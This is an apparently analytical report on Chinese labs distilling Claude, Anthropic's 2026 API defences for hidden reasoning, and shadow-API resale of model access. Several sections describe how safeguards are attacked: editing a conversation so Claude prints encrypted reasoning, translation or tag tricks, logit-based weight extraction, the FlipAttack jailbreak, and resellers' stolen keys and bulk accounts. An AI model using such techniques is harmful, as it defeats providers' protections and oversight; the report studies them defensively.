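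Kratsios offered no public proof when he accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable, and researchers told the South China Morning Post that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September advisory repeated the accusation, also without publishing evidence linking Fable's answers to K3.

The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken:

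| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Fable 5's release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws it worldwide | 3 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores it | 22 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 | 37 |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew Fable because a US order restricted foreign access and the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Fable was therefore available for about 18 of the 37 days.

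Moonshot has argued that 37 days is too short to train a state-of-the-art model, according to a blogger who writes as ignacyr. This is a good argument against any claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, since pretraining a model this large in that time would be very hard. It does not rule out using Fable in the later stages of training. At its average rate of about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude, Moonshot would have collected 750,000 in the three days in June, about 70 times the number of examples in the Shanghai experiment. Over all 18 days, it would have collected 4.5 million, which would have cost about half a million dollars at the prices above.

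Moonshot probably could not have used all the answers from July. It published test results with the launch, so it had to collect and clean the answers, train on them and test the model before 16 July. Three days of answers from June and perhaps a week from July seem a realistic limit. That could have made K3 noticeably better at coding or agentic work, but it could not account for most of K3's knowledge.

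Older Claude models were a more plausible source, because Moonshot had much longer to copy them and Anthropic names only Opus in its account of the campaign. Moonshot's progress also began well before Fable. Its K2 model scored around 19 on one widely used index of AI ability in July 2025, and K2.6 scored 44 in early 2026, according to MindStudio. K3 then came within a few points of Fable's score of about 60. Part of the rise from K2 to K2.6 reflects the change to models that reason before answering, which K2 did not do. Copying other models may also have contributed to that rise, but Fable 5 could not have.

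### K3's results on hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability soon after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the best American closed models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on such tasks as of June.

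Their first test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The institutes also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

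| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier to attack than a real network in some ways, because it had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

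The comparison is also preliminary and uses only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the results do not describe the closed models that customers use. A customer might get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

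The Decoder argues that K3's low hacking scores support the accusation of copying. Claude's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little on building exploits. A model trained on those answers could do well on general tests and poorly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

The explanation is plausible, and Zhipu's failed attempt to get cybersecurity data from Fable suggests that the safeguards can have this effect. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking than on other skills. Comparing K3 with a similar model trained on no Claude data would help test the explanation. GLM-5.2 is unsuitable because Anthropic accuses Zhipu of copying Claude too.

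K3's willingness to attempt attacks is also weak evidence of copying. A copy may well lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, but a developer can also release a model with weak safeguards without copying anything. Blocking answers about hacking may not stop a copied model from learning to hack, because finding a way through a network takes planning, programming and persistence after errors, all of which a student model could learn from harmless answers.

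### The distance between open and closed models

If copying worked perfectly, the best copies would match the latest closed models soon after release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, the delay runs from the day a public closed model first reached its score to the day the open-weight model became available to download.

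By this measure K3 was 95 days behind, so a closed model had reached K3's score by April, before Anthropic released Fable 5. K3 may have come close to Fable 5 on other tests, but here it only matched an earlier model.

Moonshot released the weights of its next version, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the same score, 337. On 3 December K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models but was 93 days behind. Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

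Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found a similar average delay of four months since January 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI had earlier estimated a delay of four to seven months for hacking alone, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. All these figures compare models that people can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

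A short delay is not itself a sign of copying from closed models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, a shorter delay than K3's. A steady delay also doesn't show that a laboratory can only follow, because a company with less computing power could stay a few months behind while doing all its own research.

### Whether copying is the core of Chinese development

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is the core of the six companies' work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The campaigns show that the companies valued American models' answers enough to take risks for them, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without copying. The best way to find out would be to train the same model twice, once with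 the copied data and once without. Only the companies could do that with their own models and data, and they have little reason to publish the result.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, also treats copying as a serious threat but is more cautious about its effect. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes how access through resellers can give Chinese models lasting abilities that eventually reach government systems. Using Epoch AI's index, it estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real progress of their own, and that these scores cannot distinguish that progress from gains through copying.

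Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has visited Moonshot, makes the strongest case for that progress in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argues that copying contributed to K3 to "a relatively small degree" at most, and that Moonshot solves many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. K3 saves computation by using only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time. It also has new ways of passing information along a text and between its layers. Moonshot says these changes, along with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

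Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* supports part of this, describing most of the new components as more efficient versions of existing ones. The exception is the connection between layers, which Moonshot's technical report credits with better performance. Moonshot could not have got these design changes from Claude's answers.

They are weaker evidence about where the training data came from, because a laboratory can invent a better design and still train it on copied answers. The figure of 2.5 doesn't settle where the data came from, because it includes improvements to the data as well as the design. Lambert's estimate is an informed judgement based on K3's quality and his knowledge of the company, but he had no access to the training data either. The evidence on K3 best fits the more moderate view that two people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters, which is that distillation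 is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Opinions also differ on what copying does to a laboratory over time. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A copier cannot collect a model's answers until it can use the model, so it starts late each time. Lambert sees an advantage in starting late, because catching up costs less than inventing the next method. He adds that a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. The two views are compatible if a laboratory spends the money it saves on its own research, as Moonshot seems to have done with K3's design.

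China's government appears to want distillation mainly for cheaper models. The documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to copy American models. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reported.

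Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct sign that copying matters to a leading Chinese model, though it comes from a single anonymous source. Zhipu still made progress. That same week it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size.

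Moonshot's main worry is computing power. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if new US chip rules cut off its access to data centres abroad. Copying may save Moonshot some work finding good training examples, but the company still needs chips to train a model on them.

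## How Anthropic changed its interface to protect model reasoning

Someone copying a model through its API can train only on what the API returns, so a developer can limit copying by changing what each answer contains. Developers started doing this before the campaigns against Claude, after researchers showed that ordinary answers could expose part of a model's weights. In 2026, Anthropic made a longer series of changes to protect Claude's reasoning traces, which are more useful to a copier than its final answers.

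### What API answers revealed in 2024

Some APIs used to show customers the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, and let them raise or lower a chosen token's score with a setting called logit bias. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to carry out the first attack that extracted exact internal details from commercial language models.

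They recovered the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

`z = W · x`

Here x is the internal state, z is the list of scores, and W is the table of weights that converts x into z. The vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens while x has only 1,024 numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Once an attacker has 1,024 independent lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore learn the size of x by counting the independent lists. The attacker can also recover W from them, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

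For under $20, the researchers recovered all of W for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that x had 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage. They also found the exact size of x in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its W would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

One layer isn't enough to run a model, but the attack showed that API features that seemed harmless separately could expose weights when combined. A provider can prevent this by hiding the probabilities, which also slows distillation, or by not letting customers use them together with logit bias. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack.

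### From visible reasoning to encrypted blocks

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. Starting with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, the API by default returned a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

A separate model summarizes the reasoning. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the API leaves out the summary unless the customer asks for it. No setting returns the original reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

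Summaries make copying less effective but don't prevent it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's test of student models trained on reasoning from Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software. A student trained only on summaries scored 71.8%, so it could still fix most of the faults. The scores don't show how much it learned from the summaries, because that also depends on how good it was before training.

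Customers usually resend the whole conversation with each request, and Claude works better on long tasks if it can see its earlier reasoning. The API therefore returns that reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software stores and sends back but cannot read. Anthropic's server then decrypts the block and gives the reasoning back to the model.

Users could still get around the encryption without breaking it, because the model could read text that they were not supposed to see. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, a user could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning in its answer by editing the conversation before a thinking block.

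### Restricting where a thinking block works

Anthropic's remedy, introduced with Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, is to check that each thinking block comes back with the context that produced it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages.

Suppose a programmer's agent has received a thinking block from Claude after several messages. If the agent's next request only adds a message at the end, the check passes. If the agent has changed anything before the block, such as a tool's description, the API returns an error. The developer can choose to have the API remove the block instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

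Anthropic also limits which models can read a reasoning block. Otherwise, someone trying to copy a strong model could collect its reasoning and send it to an older model with weaker safeguards, which might print it. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1, and no other model can read blocks from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. A conversation can still move from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, which accepts reasoning from Opus 5.5.

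On 28 September, with the release of Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic began limiting some blocks to the account that created them and any linked accounts. Previously, copiers could keep conversations from a banned account and continue them on a new one. The limit also protects any personal information in a thinking block. Someone reading the transcript can't see this information, but without the limit, anyone who obtained the transcript might be able to extract it.

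Coverage depends on the model and, for the context check, on when the customer opened the account:

| Model | Context check applies to | Block limited to its own or linked accounts | May refuse requests to reveal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | All accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes | Not listed |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No | Yes |
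| Sonnet 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | No accounts | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 and earlier | No accounts | No | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most copying there. This makes sense when copiers keep replacing banned accounts, since each replacement is subject to the check. Older accounts that escape a ban are still exempt on four of the models, which could make those accounts more valuable to resellers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, apply the check to all accounts.

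The context check also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Without that, copiers could have avoided it by switching platforms. A developer guide with the same title as the help page, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, sets out what counts as one account when a block is limited to its creator:

- On Anthropic's own API and Microsoft Foundry, it is the customer's organisation.
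- On Amazon Bedrock, it is the individual AWS account. A separate service that Anthropic runs on AWS uses the organisation.
- On Google's cloud, it is the individual project if Google manages the service, and the organisation if Anthropic does.

Accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on Amazon's or Google's cloud can share reasoning blocks, because Anthropic links those accounts automatically. Anthropic can ignore a block created by an account that is no longer in good standing if another account sends it. This rule covers Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and all the Fable models, so banning an account can make its stored reasoning useless even on models without the general account limit.

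### Refusing and charging for extraction attempts

These limits don't stop a user from asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Since the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers have detected and blocked such requests. The system now works in two stages. According to 许, it has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Anthropic says the system mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is close to the rate for its safeguards against biological weapons.

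Even with a low false-positive rate, many of the blocked requests can be innocent. If 1,000 of every million requests were attempts to extract reasoning and the classifier caught 900 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that it also blocked 999 of the other 999,000. More than half of the blocked requests would then be innocent. That share would be smaller if the actual false-positive rate were well below 0.1% or if extraction attempts were more common.

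Anthropic also makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier refuses before Claude writes anything. These refusals had been free since 2 June, so it was cheap to test which techniques worked.

The charge alone is unlikely to deter a large laboratory. A refused request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent on Fable 5.1. At that price, the 12,000 test requests one laboratory sent to Claude would have cost $120 if all had been refused. Stricter usage limits should matter more, although a laboratory can spread its tests over many accounts.

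Identity checks make those accounts harder to obtain. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, according to The Hacker News (2026). As described earlier, Anthropic can also demand identification from the holder of any account that shows signs of resale.

Legitimate resellers and platforms needed a different solution, because one customer's copying could lead to all their customers losing access. Since 20 October, a reseller can tell Anthropic which end customer sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer alone. This depends on the reseller's honesty, and a shadow API has no reason to identify customers it is helping to evade the rules.

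### What the October figures measure

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collected by about 90 to 99%, an estimate that its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to "early evidence". Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying, some within two hours of an attack starting.

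Copiers were extracting reasoning tokens at between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier rate, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because this figure refers to reasoning tokens, it gives little information about the copying of final answers, grades or records of tool use. A laboratory could send Claude as many requests as before and train on the answers without changing the reported reduction.

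The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut also matters to a copier. If the reasoning taken from Claude had fallen in proportion to the number of exchanges, a 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million. A 90% cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories in Anthropic's February disclosure made in total. Even 1.5 million is far more than the Shanghai researchers used to improve a Qwen model.

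The estimate came when Anthropic had been using the context check for only six weeks and the account limit for only two, and copiers may since have found ways around them. The accusations that the US agencies and Anthropic published in September may also have contributed to the fall, if they led some laboratories to cut back their activity or hide it better.

Anthropic's figure would also fall by the same amount whether a laboratory stopped copying models altogether or switched from extracting Claude's reasoning to copying GPT or Gemini. Zhipu had already switched models once, when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Anthropic itself warns that copiers can move to less protected models, and has urged other developers, cloud platforms and companies that run models for others to adopt similar defences.

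Copiers could also use Anthropic's older models, which have fewer of the new protections. Those models are weaker teachers but still useful, since the student that scored 80.4% had trained on reasoning from Opus 4.8. The defences therefore probably protect Anthropic's newest models better than they reduce copying overall. A better measure would combine records from several developers and track whether new student models improved more slowly.

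Other developers have a financial reason not to follow Anthropic. Copiers are paying customers, so a company that blocks them loses income that a competitor with weaker defences may gain. 许 reports that Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At Opus 5.5's list price, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million as input or $20 million as output.

### What honest developers pay

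Developers routinely edit the earlier part of a conversation. Many harnesses replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long, a technique called compaction. Others add reminders to earlier messages or change the available tools halfway through a task. All of these changes can now fail the context check, and Anthropic expects compaction to be the most common reason developers have to change their software.

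Anthropic has added approved ways to do the same things. On 14 September, two weeks after introducing the check, it released a test version of a compaction tool that can keep recent messages and their reasoning intact. Developers can also add or remove tools without altering the earlier conversation. People who use Claude Code or Anthropic's other applications don't need to do anything, so most of this work is for companies that build their own harnesses, including some that compete with Claude Code.

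A developer who needs a quick fix can let the API drop the affected blocks. Claude may then have to work through the same problem again, which can use many more output tokens, the most expensive kind. Anthropic recommends dropping the blocks only as a temporary measure.

Removing sensitive data has also become more disruptive. If a user pastes a password into a conversation and the developer later deletes it, the developer must also delete every thinking block that came after it. If the password was in the first message of a long task, Claude could lose nearly all its earlier reasoning.

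Customers who move a conversation between accounts or clouds may also lose its reasoning. A fault on 23 January 2026 showed that some were doing this before the new limits. Requests failed when they included thinking blocks from another platform, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between Amazon, Google and its own API until engineers fixed the problem. On models with the account limit, such a request now succeeds, but the answer may take longer and use more tokens.

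Hidden reasoning also makes bills harder to check. Customers pay for every token of it, even if they see only a summary or nothing. Since May 2026, the API has reported how many of the billed tokens were reasoning, but customers have to trust that number because they cannot read the text.

Customers now lose money as well as time when a request is wrongly refused. The amount is tiny for a short question, but Fable 5.1 accepts up to a million tokens in one request. A mistaken refusal of a 500,000-token request would cost the customer about $5 without the discount on repeated text.

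That discount partly offsets the inconvenience. When the beginning of a conversation stays the same, the API can reuse its earlier processing. Reused text costs $0.25 per million tokens on Fable 5.1 instead of the usual $10, so a harness that stops editing old messages may become cheaper to run.

### Visible errors or secretly worse answers

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead proposed giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. Anthropic's February measures similarly included making Claude's outputs less useful for training. AI News describes the goal as doing this without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

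Summaries come close to meeting that condition because everyone gets them. Anthropic does not have to decide which customers are trying to copy its models, and honest customers know they are not seeing the full reasoning. Under the agencies' proposal, the developer would first have to judge which accounts are suspicious, and its mistakes would stay hidden.

A visible error is much easier to deal with than a hidden one. When Anthropic's classifier refuses a request, the response gives the category, and a failed context check returns an error that a programmer can investigate. Someone wrongly blocked can rewrite the request, complain or use another model. The effects of a mistake would also last longer under the agencies' plan, because the suspicion would apply to an account and might affect every answer it received.

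The best argument for secrecy is that copiers can use visible errors to find out which techniques still work. Anthropic's charges and stricter limits only partly address this. The account limit is a compromise, in which the API drops another account's reasoning without returning an error. This may make the answer worse, but the API never deliberately gives a wrong one. Anthropic also documents the rule, and the response can list the removed blocks, so a customer who notices a problem can find the cause.

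## Shadow APIs and the unofficial resale of model access

Since October 2026, resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer sent each request, but shadow APIs hide their customers, many of whom have no interest in copying a model. Academics and engineers in China prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found sellers operating openly on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. In one Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models, an occupant says in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

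### How researchers found 17 services

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, ran the first systematic audit of what shadow APIs deliver. Their definition, given earlier, excluded Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, the aggregator OpenRouter (which discloses where it sends requests), and software that forwards a user's own key. They selected services without regard to the quality of their answers.

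The researchers looked for these services in the code that accompanies scientific papers. They started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the shadow APIs' web addresses. This turned up more projects and addresses, and they repeated the search until they found nothing new.

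They identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Because the search covered only published research code, it would have missed services that only companies or hobbyists use.

Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. A laboratory at a leading Chinese university set up another popular one, and listed some of its models as from "unknown sources". Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers published their results.

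Eleven services used open-source software, mainly OneAPI and its successor NewAPI. These programs put many companies' models behind one interface, issue new keys to customers and spread requests across a pool of accounts, so a reseller has little left to build. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that they are legitimate products that any business can use to manage its own accounts.

The market has since either grown or become easier to measure. In *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), the security company Team Cymru reports finding 10,867 resale servers in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. Most of the first 10,867 ran sub2api, a newer program that turns a flat-rate subscription into API access and bills each user separately. There are probably far fewer businesses than servers, since one seller can run many servers and some programmers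 set up their own.

### What buyers received

Zhang and colleagues bought access from three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H. On each service they tested six closed models from OpenAI and Google and two models from DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (combinations of service and model). They put the same questions to the official APIs for comparison. The tests took place between September and December 2025 and did not include Claude.

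The biggest difference was in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. The official model got 83.82% right, while the three resellers' versions each got about 37%. One question concerned a woman in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that cannot handle high-risk pregnancies. The correct answer is that doctors should treat her first and transfer her after a written request. The official model gave that answer every time, and the three resold versions never did.

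Other models held up much better. The shadow APIs' GPT-5 mini and the official version were both right or both wrong on at least 92% of the medical questions. Results also varied by seller. On mathematics and science, service E averaged less than 3 percentage points below the official models. Service A averaged almost 10 points below, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official version on a mathematics competition.

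The researchers also tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With FlipAttack, a trick that reverses the characters in a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67. With a different trick, GPT-5 mini scored very low both officially (0.02) and through service A (0.04).

The resellers' versions of Gemini may have scored lower because they were less capable, not because they were safer. A model has to work out the reversed text before it can give a harmful answer, and a weakened model may fail at that step. A safety researcher who used a shadow API could therefore conclude that Google's model was less dangerous than it was.

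### Why a failed fingerprint is not proof

Model fingerprinting is an attempt to identify a model from how it answers. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of questions chosen to bring out differences between models. It calculated how far the answers were from those of 60 known models and reported the closest one. The table shows the closest model for each endpoint.

| Model advertised | Service A | Service E | Service H |
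|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5 mini | As advertised | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another DeepSeek V3 version | As advertised | Gemma 2 9B |
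| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the LLMmap test. To check LLMmap's accuracy, the researchers set up their own endpoints, some serving the advertised model and some serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of 24 such endpoints would fail, so false positives alone do not explain the eleven failures.

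But the researchers' own endpoints had no reseller in between. A reseller can change a genuine model's answers by adding hidden instructions or altering its settings, and the tool might then identify the wrong model. The tool also returns the closest model in its reference set even if the match is poor. The GPT-5 from services A and E came closest to GLM-4-9B, a small model from Zhipu, but at distances of 21 and 23.5, compared with 13 between the official GPT-5 and its own reference.

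The resold GPT-5 also did too well for such a small model, scoring only 2 to 8 points below the official version on competition mathematics. A second method, which compares large samples of answers, found that it differed from the official GPT-5, though the cause may not have been a different model.

Some of the apparent substitutions would also have lost the seller money. Service E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the fingerprinting tool identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $2.50. Either the tool was wrong or the service was getting the newer model for far less than Google's price.

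An endpoint can also pass the test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, including on the endpoints that did badly on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect the sellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. The three services also scored almost identically, which might mean they shared a supplier, though the researchers could not establish the cause.

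An endpoint's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost. The researchers advise anyone who has to use a shadow API to repeat the tests daily or every few thousand requests, because a seller can change the model after passing a test.

### Which buyers reach a closed model

Of the 18 endpoints that claimed to offer an OpenAI or Google model, 15 most closely matched a model from the right company, though not always the advertised one. The other three most closely matched small Chinese models that anyone can download. On this evidence, most buyers get around the regional restrictions, and a minority pay for a model they could have had for free. The proportions could be very different at other services, or for Claude.

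The developer cannot identify the reseller's customers. It sees only the reseller's account when the reseller uses the real model, and nothing when the reseller substitutes another company's model. Customers who get bad answers from the substitute may still blame the developer.

One account can also hide very different customers. Anthropic investigated an account that had helped with biology research and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

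Traffic data provides only limited evidence of copying. Seventeen of the servers that Team Cymru studied sent requests directly to Anthropic, and they uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. According to Markovic, this could be a sign of large-scale automated copying, but the researchers could not read the requests. Ordinary programming with an agent would look similar, because the agent's harness resends much of the conversation with each request.

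### How resellers undercut the official price

Resold access usually costs much less than official access, though it should cost more if regional bans were the only reason for this market. Qian found sellers charging about one yuan for each dollar of official credit, and puts typical discounts at 70 to 90%. Her account relies partly on informal conversations, but separate price tracking supports it. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package worth $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The ten cheapest sellers he tracked had typical discounts of 94 to 98%.

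Shared subscriptions explain part of this. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose the plan allows usage worth $2,000 at API prices. A reseller could divide it among ten people and charge them $30 each. Each would get $200 worth of usage for 85% less than the API price, and the reseller would make $100. Flat-rate plans depend on most subscribers using less than their limit, but a reseller keeps the plan in constant use.

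Resellers also misuse discounts for companies and universities, collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, and buy other people's unused allowances. According to Willison, some send customers' requests through a business's unprotected support chatbot so that the business pays.

Different people supply each part of this trade. Some register accounts in bulk, some provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and some look for ways around the developer's checks. When a check requires a live selfie, agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete it. Of the 26 companies sponsoring sub2api, 15 sell model access, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell accounts. If a developer shuts down one reseller, the suppliers can work with another.

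Anthropic says resellers often use stolen API keys. These are cheaper still because the victim pays for the usage. They also get past the controls described earlier, since they belong to accounts with a real owner, a valid payment method and an ordinary history.

A stolen key can keep working for weeks. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took companies' AI keys from their software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One member also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Anthropic does not say that the group sold AI access, but a reseller could find keys in the same ways.

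The discounts can also be smaller than they look, because a reseller that keeps switching accounts loses Anthropic's lower rate for repeated text. On Fable 5.1, a customer with a 90% discount on the full price would pay $1 per million tokens for such text, four times the $0.25 Anthropic charges. Official access could therefore be cheaper for an agent that resends a long conversation at every step.

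### Selling the customers' conversations

Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit lies in selling customers' conversations, and that cheap access serves mainly to attract customers. Some resellers charge nothing at all and take users' data as payment, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*

These conversations can contain passwords and company secrets as well as the coding tasks that laboratories want, and some developers warn of fraud and blackmail. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning are available online with no explanation of where they came from. But when Qian wrote in spring 2026, there was no proof that resellers were systematically selling their records.

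Anthropic's September report identified SenseTime, the first named buyer of the recorded conversations. The intermediaries that recorded them included other companies' apps, so some of the users may have been in countries where Claude is available and thought they were using an ordinary app. SenseTime did not need a Claude account to buy the conversations, so Anthropic could not have stopped the purchase by closing one.

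MiniMax ran its own resale service. If Anthropic is right about the service's purpose, MiniMax used it to collect paying customers' conversations as training data without going through a vendor. Anthropic has not named the vendors or the shell company behind MiniMax's service, or said how many conversations were sold or collected, so outsiders cannot judge the size of this trade.

A laboratory that buys conversations from a reseller may get "Claude" answers that came from GLM or Qwen if the reseller swaps models. The records also lack Claude's full reasoning, and Anthropic's new limits on thinking blocks make that reasoning harder to recover. The buyer can still read the final answers and the record of the agent's work.

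### Whether bans create this market

Qian argues that each new restriction creates a business for whoever can get around it. China's internet censorship led to a trade in software for evading it, and identity checks led to a trade in false identities. A reader of ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Qian's article, commented that the result is "not necessarily less access, but less visible access". Gomes makes a similar argument about AI restrictions in general.

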